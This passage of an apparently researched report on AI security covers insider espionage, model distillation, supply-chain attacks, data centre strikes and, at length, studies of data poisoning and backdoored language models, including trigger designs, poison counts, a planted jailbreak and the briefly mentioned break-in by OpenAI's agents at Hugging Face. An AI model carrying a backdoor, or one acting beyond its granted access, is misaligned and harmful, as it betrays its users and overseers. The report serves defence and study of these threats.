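Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats, and the FBI's director called such work a counterintelligence priority. But neither they nor the complaint said that a foreign state had directed Alfozan, as National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes.

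Prosecutors allege that Alfozan has close connections to Saudi Arabia. They say a member of the royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there, and that before his arrest he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers reply that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. In October the prosecutors suggested that his motive might have been to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

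They also say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool with access to company information, about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a state-backed AI company. A few months earlier, RAND had warned that an internal assistant that can search widely may show employees information they have no permission to see. A company that restricts what each employee can see has to apply the same limits to its AI tools.

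Alfozan's lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Some of his contacts may have an innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was well known among people who do business between Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi communications minister had attended a round table he hosted. That would not explain dozens of secret recordings, if he made them, but someone might make such recordings to advance their own career or business.

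In November prosecutors conceded in court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, so further charges remain possible. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

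For now, the Google case is much stronger evidence than the OpenAI case that insiders steal AI secrets to benefit a foreign state. Nobody disputes that staff found a recorder in OpenAI's office, so that case is better evidence that a frontier developer's office is easy to bug.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires no spy. A company asks a rival's model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. For each answer, training reduces the quantity

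L = −[log q(y₁) + log q(y₂) + … + log q(yₙ)]

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the rival's answer and q is the probability the student gives to each one after reading the question and the tokens before it. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to write the same answer itself.

Developers often legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation becomes a security problem when a competitor distils a developer's model in breach of the terms on which it bought access, or through accounts that hide its identity.

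Copying a model by collecting its answers is fairly easy to disguise because the questions can look like ordinary business use. Suppose a company wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the running cost RAND used in 2024, the answers would cost $5,000 to generate. Even at ten times that price, the company would pay only $50,000. If it spread the questions evenly over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would send ten a day. No single account would stand out, so the developer has to look for signs that accounts are connected, such as shared payment details or questions that follow a common pattern.

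In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. This is more serious than a complaint from a commercial rival, but it is still one government's accusation and, unlike the verdict against Ding, did not result from a trial.

How much a student model gains from training on a rival's answers depends largely on what it can already do. The answers can teach it to imitate the rival on the kinds of question the buyer asked. They do not include the rival's weights, its failed experiments or the methods that produced the answers, though a careful observer can infer some of those methods. RAND cites reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders easily noticed and reverse-engineered.

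The case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell how much of a company's progress comes from copying. Its V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing and budget. RAND attributes this partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models, which is not necessarily theft because a company can distil its own models. The low cost is also misleading, because the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A company without those servers could have bought the same model outputs and achieved much less.

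The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months, but this gap doesn't show whether Chinese developers relied on copying. A copier would lag because it has to wait for the original to appear, but a capable developer that copied nothing might trail by just as much. Distillation probably helps followers stay close at low cost. It is less likely to put them ahead, because a student model trained only to imitate has no better answers to learn from.

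Developers can make copying harder by checking customers' identities and revealing less about how a model reached its answer. RAND's ISL2 includes limits on the information that public interfaces expose. But customers pay for the answers, so a developer can't withhold much without making the product worse.

### Whether to exclude foreign staff

The OpenAI case bears on an older dispute about whether frontier developers should employ people from rival states. Some would bar them from sensitive work or from the companies altogether, while others would vet everyone based on the access they need and how they behave.

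The first argument for exclusion is that a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home or make a loyal citizen feel obliged to help. Background checks are also less reliable for people who have spent most of their lives in a country that will not cooperate. RAND considers planted employees hard to detect even at ISL4, and one spy on the right team could leak enough secrets to outweigh the contributions of many honest colleagues.

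Excluding foreign nationals would not remove the threat, however. A foreign service that can't place its own citizen can bribe, blackmail or seduce an American, and RAND lists all three as attack vectors. The most useful warning signs in the two cases were also behavioural. Ding was running a company in China while employed at Google, and Alfozan allegedly kept appearing near a room he had no reason to visit. A company could look for such behaviour in employees of any nationality.

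Because spies are rare, vetting is likely to flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a company of 3,000 people employs three spies, and its checks flag 80 per cent of spies and 2 per cent of honest staff. The checks would flag two or three spies and about 60 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 26 would be a spy. Dismissing everyone flagged would do a lot of harm for little gain, so the company would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely or to limit access for a while. Excluding all foreign staff is cruder still. If 1,000 of the 3,000 were foreign, including all three spies, the company would lose 997 honest people to remove three spies.

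Much of a developer's knowledge is in its researchers' heads, and they take it with them when they leave. A company that expels a researcher over a possible leak therefore loses more than that person's work, and may send a resentful former employee with the same knowledge to a rival. The Shanghai talent plan and the alleged approach to Alfozan suggest that foreign governments are already recruiting. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born in China, so a ban aimed at that country would be especially damaging.

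A developer could not easily adopt such a ban without a government decision. US law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents, such as Alfozan, because of their citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

The case for vetting by access and conduct is stronger for most staff, provided that compartments limit what any one person can take. The two positions differ less at the highest security level. ISL5 calls for cleared staff or an equivalent check, and the draft SL5 standard also sorts personnel into tiers. A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, so a developer that relied on clearances would exclude most foreign researchers from its most sensitive work. If the equivalent check were open to foreigners and strict enough to trust, the developer could keep some of them on that work, but it would probably need government help to investigate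 their lives abroad.

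## Tampering with hardware, software and training

An attack on integrity leaves a system running, but its owner can no longer trust it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide such attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The crudest form of subversion gives a model a general political slant, which testers can find by asking it political questions. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The most serious case would be a model with a secret loyalty, which would pursue the attacker's interests in any situation, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this, but that models may soon be able to.

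States are probably the most likely attackers. Criminals have less reason to tamper with AI systems, because theft and ransom pay better. An attacker can tamper with equipment before it is delivered, with software and models that many companies share, or with training data and checkpoints.

### Hardware and firmware altered before delivery

Anyone who handles equipment before it reaches the data centre could alter its physical parts or its firmware, the low-level software stored inside a device that starts and controls it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes cables, cooling and power systems among the possible targets. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so an attacker's code there can survive even if the owner wipes the machine's disks and reinstalls everything. The attacker could then read data, introduce small errors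 into calculations or shut machines down at a chosen moment.

The extent of the damage depends on which part the attacker controls. An altered cable affects one link, while an altered management system could affect the whole site. The management system usually reaches each server through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the server is switched off. Nobody could maintain 100,000 machines by hand, so central software sends instructions to thousands of these controllers at once. An intruder who takes over that software can do the same.

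The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier". It recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive on the site, with its own isolation, monitoring and checks on firmware suppliers. Ordinary security tools may not help much once an intruder is inside, because most can't inspect data as fast as accelerators exchange it. Confidential computing can stop a controller from reading data in use, but not from switching the machine off.

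Only a few companies make the main AI components, so buyers have little power to demand better security, and many sites share the same flaws. Suppose each supplier's firmware has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. An operator that buys everything from one supplier has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in every machine. If it buys equally from five suppliers with independent flaws, the chance that at least some machines are flawed rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that all of them are falls to 1 in 100,000. Using several suppliers therefore suits a service that runs many separate copies of a model. It suits a training run much less, because errors in a fifth of the machines could spoil the whole calculation.

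An operator can look for altered firmware by comparing each device's copy with the manufacturer's digitally signed copy. This catches changes made after signing, but not those made by someone inside the manufacturer. Physical inspection works best against widespread tampering. If an attacker has altered ten servers out of 10,000, an operator that takes apart 100 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If the attacker altered the design itself, every server contains the evidence, though an inspector still has to recognise it.

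### Dependence on Chinese-made components

IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, reports that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. This gives China access to the supply chain. IAPS also notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years.

The claim that China has used these components to tamper with AI data centres, or plans to, is an inference, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case. The lack of known cases is somewhat more reassuring here than it is for weight theft, because an altered part stays in the victim's building, where it can be examined. But few operators take their equipment apart, and a deliberate flaw in firmware can look exactly like an accidental one.

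China also has reasons to avoid this method. If investigators traced an implant to a Chinese factory, China would be the obvious suspect, and Chinese exporters could lose customers around the world. Remote hacking is easier to deny. A dormant implant would be most attractive as a reserve for a crisis, when exposure would matter less.

IAPS wants governments to map the dependence on Chinese components first, then move supply to more trusted countries. In the United States, it suggests that the Commerce Department work with the defence and homeland security departments on the mapping, then discourage Chinese sourcing through its rules on technology supply chains and conditions on export licences. The mapping would be laborious because a power unit assembled in Mexico may contain a Chinese circuit board, and the assembler may not know who made every chip on it. Replacing the components would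 then require other factories with enough capacity, and time to test their products before installing them in large numbers.

Governments could start by replacing parts that are programmable, connected to a network and able to disrupt many machines. For example, one power controller with firmware and a network connection may affect many servers. The case for replacing steel racks is much weaker because they can't run code. Moving production would reduce China's power to withhold parts, including replacements for broken equipment, but it would not end the risk of tampering. IAPS warns that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

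### Shared software and model repositories

AI developers rely on free software libraries written by outsiders, and their systems often download new versions automatically. An attacker who alters one popular library can therefore get into many companies' systems at once. Attackers did this at least twice in spring 2026 with software that AI companies use.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. The altered versions stole credentials and spread to clusters run with Kubernetes, standard software for managing programs across many machines, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report them to PyPI, the public repository that distributed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces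 the attack to Trivy, a tool the project used to scan its code for security problems.

FutureSearch found the attack because the attackers made a mistake. Their program launched so many copies of itself that it crashed one of the firm's machines, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). A more careful version might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say in *Security Townhall Updates* that it was about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360 says the versions were discovered at 11:48 and quarantined at 13:38, which would make it about three hours. A company checking whether it was exposed would be wise to assume the longer period. LiteLLM says customers who used its official packaged version were safe because that version specifies exactly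 which release of each component to install. This practice, called pinning, keeps out a newly altered release, but it can delay urgent security fixes.

A similar attack reached OpenAI in May. On the 11th, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, according to TechNadu's *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact* (2026). Paganini's *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (2026) reports that the attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed credentials stored in internal code repositories. The French developer Mistral said the attack had affected it too.

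OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine. An attacker with a stolen certificate could pass off malicious software as OpenAI's own.

Neither incident is known to have changed a model. Both attacks targeted credentials, which an intruder could later use to change code, data or weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed how exposed shared repositories are.

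Someone who downloads a model from such a repository also gets whatever behaviour was trained into it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models from many families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it but does not prove that nobody tampered with its training. A frontier developer trains its own main models, but it may use other models to write or filter training data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a hidden loyalty to its successors this way. In experiments they cite, one model passed a trait to another through apparently unrelated data, but only when both came from the same base model.

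### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker can poison public data without a break-in, but can't be sure that a developer will collect it, keep it after filtering or train a model on enough of it. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so the attack seemed to get harder as training sets grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained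 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Developers also normally train a model further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as clean training continued.

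Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether an attacker could get material into the data by posting comments on ordinary websites. They estimated the chance of success for a randomly chosen page as

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker's comment would reach the training data from about 0.13 per cent of pages. That figure multiplies the share of pages with a comment section, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of the remaining pages that pass quality filters. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which automated posting could plausibly do. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 of those documents. The estimate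 also comes from simulations and one public set of filters. Some websites would block the posts, and a frontier developer may filter more strictly.

Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent, which suggests that larger models recover better.

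In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program that the attacker could change at any time.

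The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary file path containing a company's name. An attacker has to put the rare string where the agent will read it, but the ordinary path may already be on the victim's computer. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the path triggered the backdoor on 13.1 per cent of requests in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. The rare string triggered it on only 10.5 per cent of requests in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

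Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 8 per cent would be enough to produce the 92.7 per cent score. The measure is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can try many times, but it doesn't mean that the agent obeyed in nine out of ten attempts.

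The strong result also took far more than 250 poisoned documents. It used a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 500,000 documents, since Hu and colleagues' lowest rate, 0.0005 per cent, corresponds to 2,500. At Graf and colleagues' success rate, an attacker would have to post comments on some 385 million pages to place 500,000 documents, and on about 1.9 million to place 2,500. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run that used the rare string as the trigger. Nobody has shown what 2,500 documents would do with the more effective trigger.

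| Experiment | Largest model | Amount of poison | Result | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Worked at every size | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues: preference for a company | 1.3 billion | 0.1 per cent of tokens | 19-point shift | 2.6-point shift |
| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, ordinary path | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | Emerged during fine-tuning | 92.7 per cent of requests |
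| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, rare string | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | Emerged during fine-tuning | 1.4 per cent of requests |

The later two studies may have reached different results on fine-tuning because they planted different things. Clean examples have many chances to correct a general preference, which can affect many answers, but they may not remove a backdoor because they never contain its trigger. The design of the documents also mattered. When Hu and colleagues replaced documents that stated the false rule as a fact with imitation conversations that demonstrated it, success with the ordinary path fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent.

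All these models are tiny by frontier standards. The results make it likely that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour in a larger model too. They don't show that so few could plant a lasting and useful backdoor in a frontier model. The closest thing to a real case involves a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Banerjee and Aarne report that text he planted in public code repositories in 2025 entered the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model and let users bypass its safety rules. They cite an account he co-wrote, and outsiders can't easily check what DeepSeek trained on.

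### Altered checkpoints and swapped models

An attacker inside the developer's network has more direct options. Post-training data, the smaller and mostly private collection used to teach a model how to behave, is a promising target because the attacker can study the filters and then write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less strictly than text from the web.

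The attacker could also alter a saved checkpoint. If the run resumes from it after a failure, all later training builds on the altered weights. Crude changes are easy to spot because random damage causes a jump in the model's error, which developers record throughout training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the real checkpoint with it.

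Developers can detect a swapped checkpoint file with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. They sign the hash when they save the checkpoint and compare it before they use the file again. Once a model is in service, they can repeat the check on the running copies. The check is harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. A valid signature also proves only that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, so a model trained on poisoned data would still pass.

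How much work a developer loses depends on when the tampering began. If an attacker alters a checkpoint on day 30 of a run and the developer notices on day 80, it can restart from the day 29 checkpoint, losing 51 days of work. If the training data was poisoned from the first day, there may be no clean checkpoint to return to.

### Whether audits can find what prevention misses

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers need secure infrastructure, audits of training data and audits of finished models, because each can catch attacks that the others miss. (They add a fourth layer: monitoring and restricting models in use.)

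The proposed infrastructure measures include approval by more than one person before anyone changes a dataset or releases a model, storage that nobody can overwrite, and logs that an intruder can't edit. Developers would also divide knowledge of the data filters among teams and regularly plant known bad samples to check that the filters still work. These measures protect well against swapped models and altered private data, but they don't protect against data that was already poisoned on a public website when the developer collected it.

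Some of the measures are expensive. A full audit trail would include the weights at every training step, which comes to 200,000 terabytes for a 2-terabyte model trained over 100,000 steps. Every extra copy is also a target for theft, so a developer might keep full copies of the weights from only a few steps and hashes of the rest.

Training sets are so large that auditing them is difficult. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents lets one in 1,000 through, so an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to submit 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those documents would make up only about 0.0003 per cent of a 100-trillion-token training set. They assume that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. If the same filter wrongly rejected 1 per cent of good text, the developer would also lose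 a trillion useful tokens.

Filters can remove poisoned training data only if they can recognise it. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even with exact information about how the attack worked. They think it may be easier to start from a particular bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and search for the data responsible. This approach helps only if the developer has already guessed what the attacker wants.

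Auditors of a finished model can question it or examine its weights. Questioning rarely exposes a backdoor, because the auditor would have to guess the input that triggers it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes what a US intelligence research programme learned from several years of work on better methods. One approach looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when auditors have known clean ones for comparison, but the signs of tampering are fainter in large models. The other works backwards to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing.

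Neither approach solves the problem for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs to search. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, so finding one doesn't prove there was an attack. They concluded that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor without harming the rest of the model.

A search for a backdoor may produce useful clues even if it does not find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with a known backdoor triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, but a developer that suspects tampering could use such clues to narrow its search. However, a search that finds nothing is not good evidence that the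 model is clean.

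## Physical attacks and the disruption of power and networks

An attacker who only wants to stop the machines doesn't have to stay hidden, whereas someone who steals a checkpoint or poisons a model usually does. Such an attacker also has more places to strike, because a data centre fails if it loses its electricity, cooling or network. In March 2026 Iranian drones put several commercial data centres in the Gulf out of action, apparently the first time a military attack had disabled a major cloud company's facilities.

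### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. Each zone is a group of data centres far enough from the other zones that one fire or power cut should not affect two of them. All the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). A customer with copies in two zones can keep operating if either one fails.

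On 1 March, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 pm local time and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut off both the mains power and the generators. The next morning an Amazon zone in Bahrain also lost power. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a monitoring firm's copy of Amazon's notices, shows that Amazon called this a "localized power issue" for most of the day and expected repairs to take at least a day. Early on 3 March Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that another had landed near a Bahrain site and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

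Two of the three UAE zones could barely function, and customers lost computing, storage and database services. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that the standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once. Those plans work well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of a long outage in a given year, two or more would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. That calculation doesn't apply in a war, because an enemy with enough drones can hit all three zones in one day.

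The attackers may have destroyed fairly few machines. An internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider reportedly listed 14 server racks out of service and five more affected at the worst-hit site. The figures come second-hand from the Czech portal Centrum.cz and may be an early count. If they are roughly right, most of the outage came from damage to the building, its power and its cooling.

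Further attacks interrupted the repairs. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from a networking company that uses AWS, reports that a second Bahrain zone was having problems by 24 March. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that another strike damaged an Amazon site there around the start of April, though Amazon declined to comment. Amazon said on 30 April that recovery would take several months. In July, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed the company's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

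On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The outage, which Amazon first expected to last at least a day, had by then lasted six and a half months. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that Amazon's next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

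### What customers, insurers and builders did next

On 3 March, Amazon advised its customers to back up their data and consider moving it out of the Middle East. Most of them re-established their operations elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach, according to a September notice from Amazon quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Others had waited too long. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS for its own customers, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that work in Bahrain had stopped and could not be moved or restored from backups there. Recovery plans therefore need to include keeping a current copy of the data in another region before an attack, because it may be impossible to retrieve one from the damaged site afterwards.

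Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf states reportedly cost the company $150 million in customer credits, none of it insured (Moneywise, *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*). That figure does not include the buildings or the machines.

Ordinary commercial insurance excludes war, and many Gulf businesses had dropped the extra cover in recent years to save money. An S&P analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* said the annual price of war cover for property in the region had risen from well under 1 per cent of a building's value to between 6 and 8 per cent. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, that a $100 million policy that had cost $250,000 a year now cost $5 million. He also said that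 the most cover a data centre developer could buy for a single property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

For the largest sites, the fall in available insurance matters more than its price. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a campus that OpenAI and Oracle will operate in Abu Dhabi, costs about $30 billion for one gigawatt. Its owners could have insured 10% of that before the war, but only about 0.3% by April. The owners, their lenders or a government would therefore have to bear almost all the risk.

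Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has nevertheless continued without broad stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Developers that have already signed contracts and started building would lose a lot by leaving, so this is limited evidence of their confidence. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new commitments. The UAE is considering spreading the rest of its planned five-gigawatt campus across the country, and may put some buildings underground or protect them with interceptors.

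### Stopping a site without hitting it

A frontier data centre can draw as much electricity as a city. Power arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, where large transformers reduce the voltage to a level the site can use. Each transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and only a few factories make them, mostly to order. In 2024 the US President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers.

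Batteries can keep a data centre running for minutes, and diesel generators can do so for as long as fuel arrives. But enough generators to power a gigawatt of accelerators would be very expensive, and a training run can resume from a checkpoint after a short outage. Microsoft has said that one of its newest AI sites has no generators or battery backup for its accelerators because the local grid is so reliable. This is sensible for ordinary faults, which utilities usually repair quickly, but riskier if an attacker intends to cause a long outage.

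Attacks on power grids have often done less lasting damage than the waiting times for replacement equipment suggest. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, but the utility rerouted power, so few customers noticed, and it finished repairs in 27 days. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without electricity, some of them for several days while the utility made repairs. When hackers cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. Russia's bombardment of the Ukrainian grid since 2022 has done far more lasting damage because Russia repeatedly strikes equipment that engineers have repaired.

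When a substation fails, it is harder to reroute power to a large AI site than to a town, because few nearby lines can carry an extra gigawatt. Data centres can also disconnect from the grid after very small disturbances. In July 2024 a fault on one transmission line in northern Virginia led some 60 data centres to switch to their own backup power at almost the same moment, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The sites kept working, but a sudden change on that scale can destabilise the grid.

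Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site from natural gas. They then depend less on the substation and more on a pipeline, and few could store enough gas to run for long if the pipeline failed. Gas and electricity supplies also depend on each other. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the power cuts worse.

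Almost all the electricity that enters an accelerator leaves it as heat, so a failure of cooling stops the machines very quickly. The temperature of the cooling water rises at a rate of

P / (m × c)

where P is the heat produced, m is the mass of the water and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. A rack that produces 120 kilowatts and holds 100 kilograms of water would warm it by 30 degrees in under two minutes if the flow stopped. The machines normally shut themselves down before they suffer damage, so this kind of failure costs time more often than hardware. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours.

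The fibre-optic cables connecting a site to the outside world often meet at a few exchanges, so cables from different companies may run through the same building or trench. Saboteurs cut long-distance cables in several parts of France during the 2024 Olympics and disrupted internet service. How much losing its connection would hurt an AI developer depends on what the site does. A training run inside a single campus can continue for some time without an outside connection. A site that answers users' questions becomes useless at once, as does a training run spread over several cities, because its sites have to exchange results constantly.

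### The cost of an idle site

Accelerators lose their value quickly because better ones replace them, so an idle site wastes money even if nothing in it is broken. If it cost C dollars and has a useful life of n years, each idle day wastes

C / (365 × n)

Stargate UAE costs $30 billion for one gigawatt. Assuming a life of four years, the loss is about $20.5 million a day, or $625 million a month. EnterpriseAM does not say whether the $30 billion includes the chips. If it doesn't, the loss is higher. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total, which gives $34 million to $41 million a day. But the buildings will last much longer than four years, so spreading their cost over that period overstates the loss.

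The wait for a large transformer ranges from 80 to 210 weeks. An outage of 80 weeks, or about 18 months, would waste $11.5 billion. An outage of 210 weeks would last slightly longer than the assumed life of the site, so the machines would be obsolete before the power came back.

Most outages would cost far less than this. If the site has five equal transformers and needs four, losing one idles no machines, while losing two idles a quarter of them and wastes $2.9 billion over 80 weeks. The utility might also find a spare, since American utilities share a stock of them, and the owner could move some of the accelerators to another building. A large transformer typically costs several million dollars, so a compatible spare would pay for itself if it shortened a full outage by a single day. The calculation also leaves out the lead a developer loses while its rivals keep working, which might be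 the loss it cares about most.

### Gladstone AI's $20,000 attack

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Perrigo, who covered the firm's report in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, saw a version with the details of the attack removed. If the data centre has a four-year life, the outage would waste between $250 million and $500 million, at least 12,500 times the $20,000 cost of the attack.

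Two researchers spent a year on the report and visited a large company's data centre with former special forces personnel. They also heard of an attempted attack on an unnamed component at another site, which would have shut down the whole facility for months if it had succeeded. China makes many of the parts needed for repairs, some of which are back-ordered for several years, and the researchers expect it to delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to a decisive lead.

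The redactions may well be justified, since a description detailed enough to check could also help an attacker. But they leave readers unable to tell which component the attack targets, how many sites depend on it, whether owners keep spares or how likely the attack is to succeed. If a $20,000 attack works one time in 50, each success costs an average of $1 million, and attackers who are caught may go to prison. The $20,000 might also cover only equipment, not reconnaissance or people. According to the paper, White House officials received the full text, so the government can test the claim.

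Whatever the exact figure, a cheap attack can do expensive damage. The Metcalf attack caused around $15 million of damage and presumably cost its perpetrators very little. Gladstone also claims that a cheap attack could stop an AI site for six months or more, but none of the three grid attacks described above caused comparable disruption.

### Who may shoot down a drone

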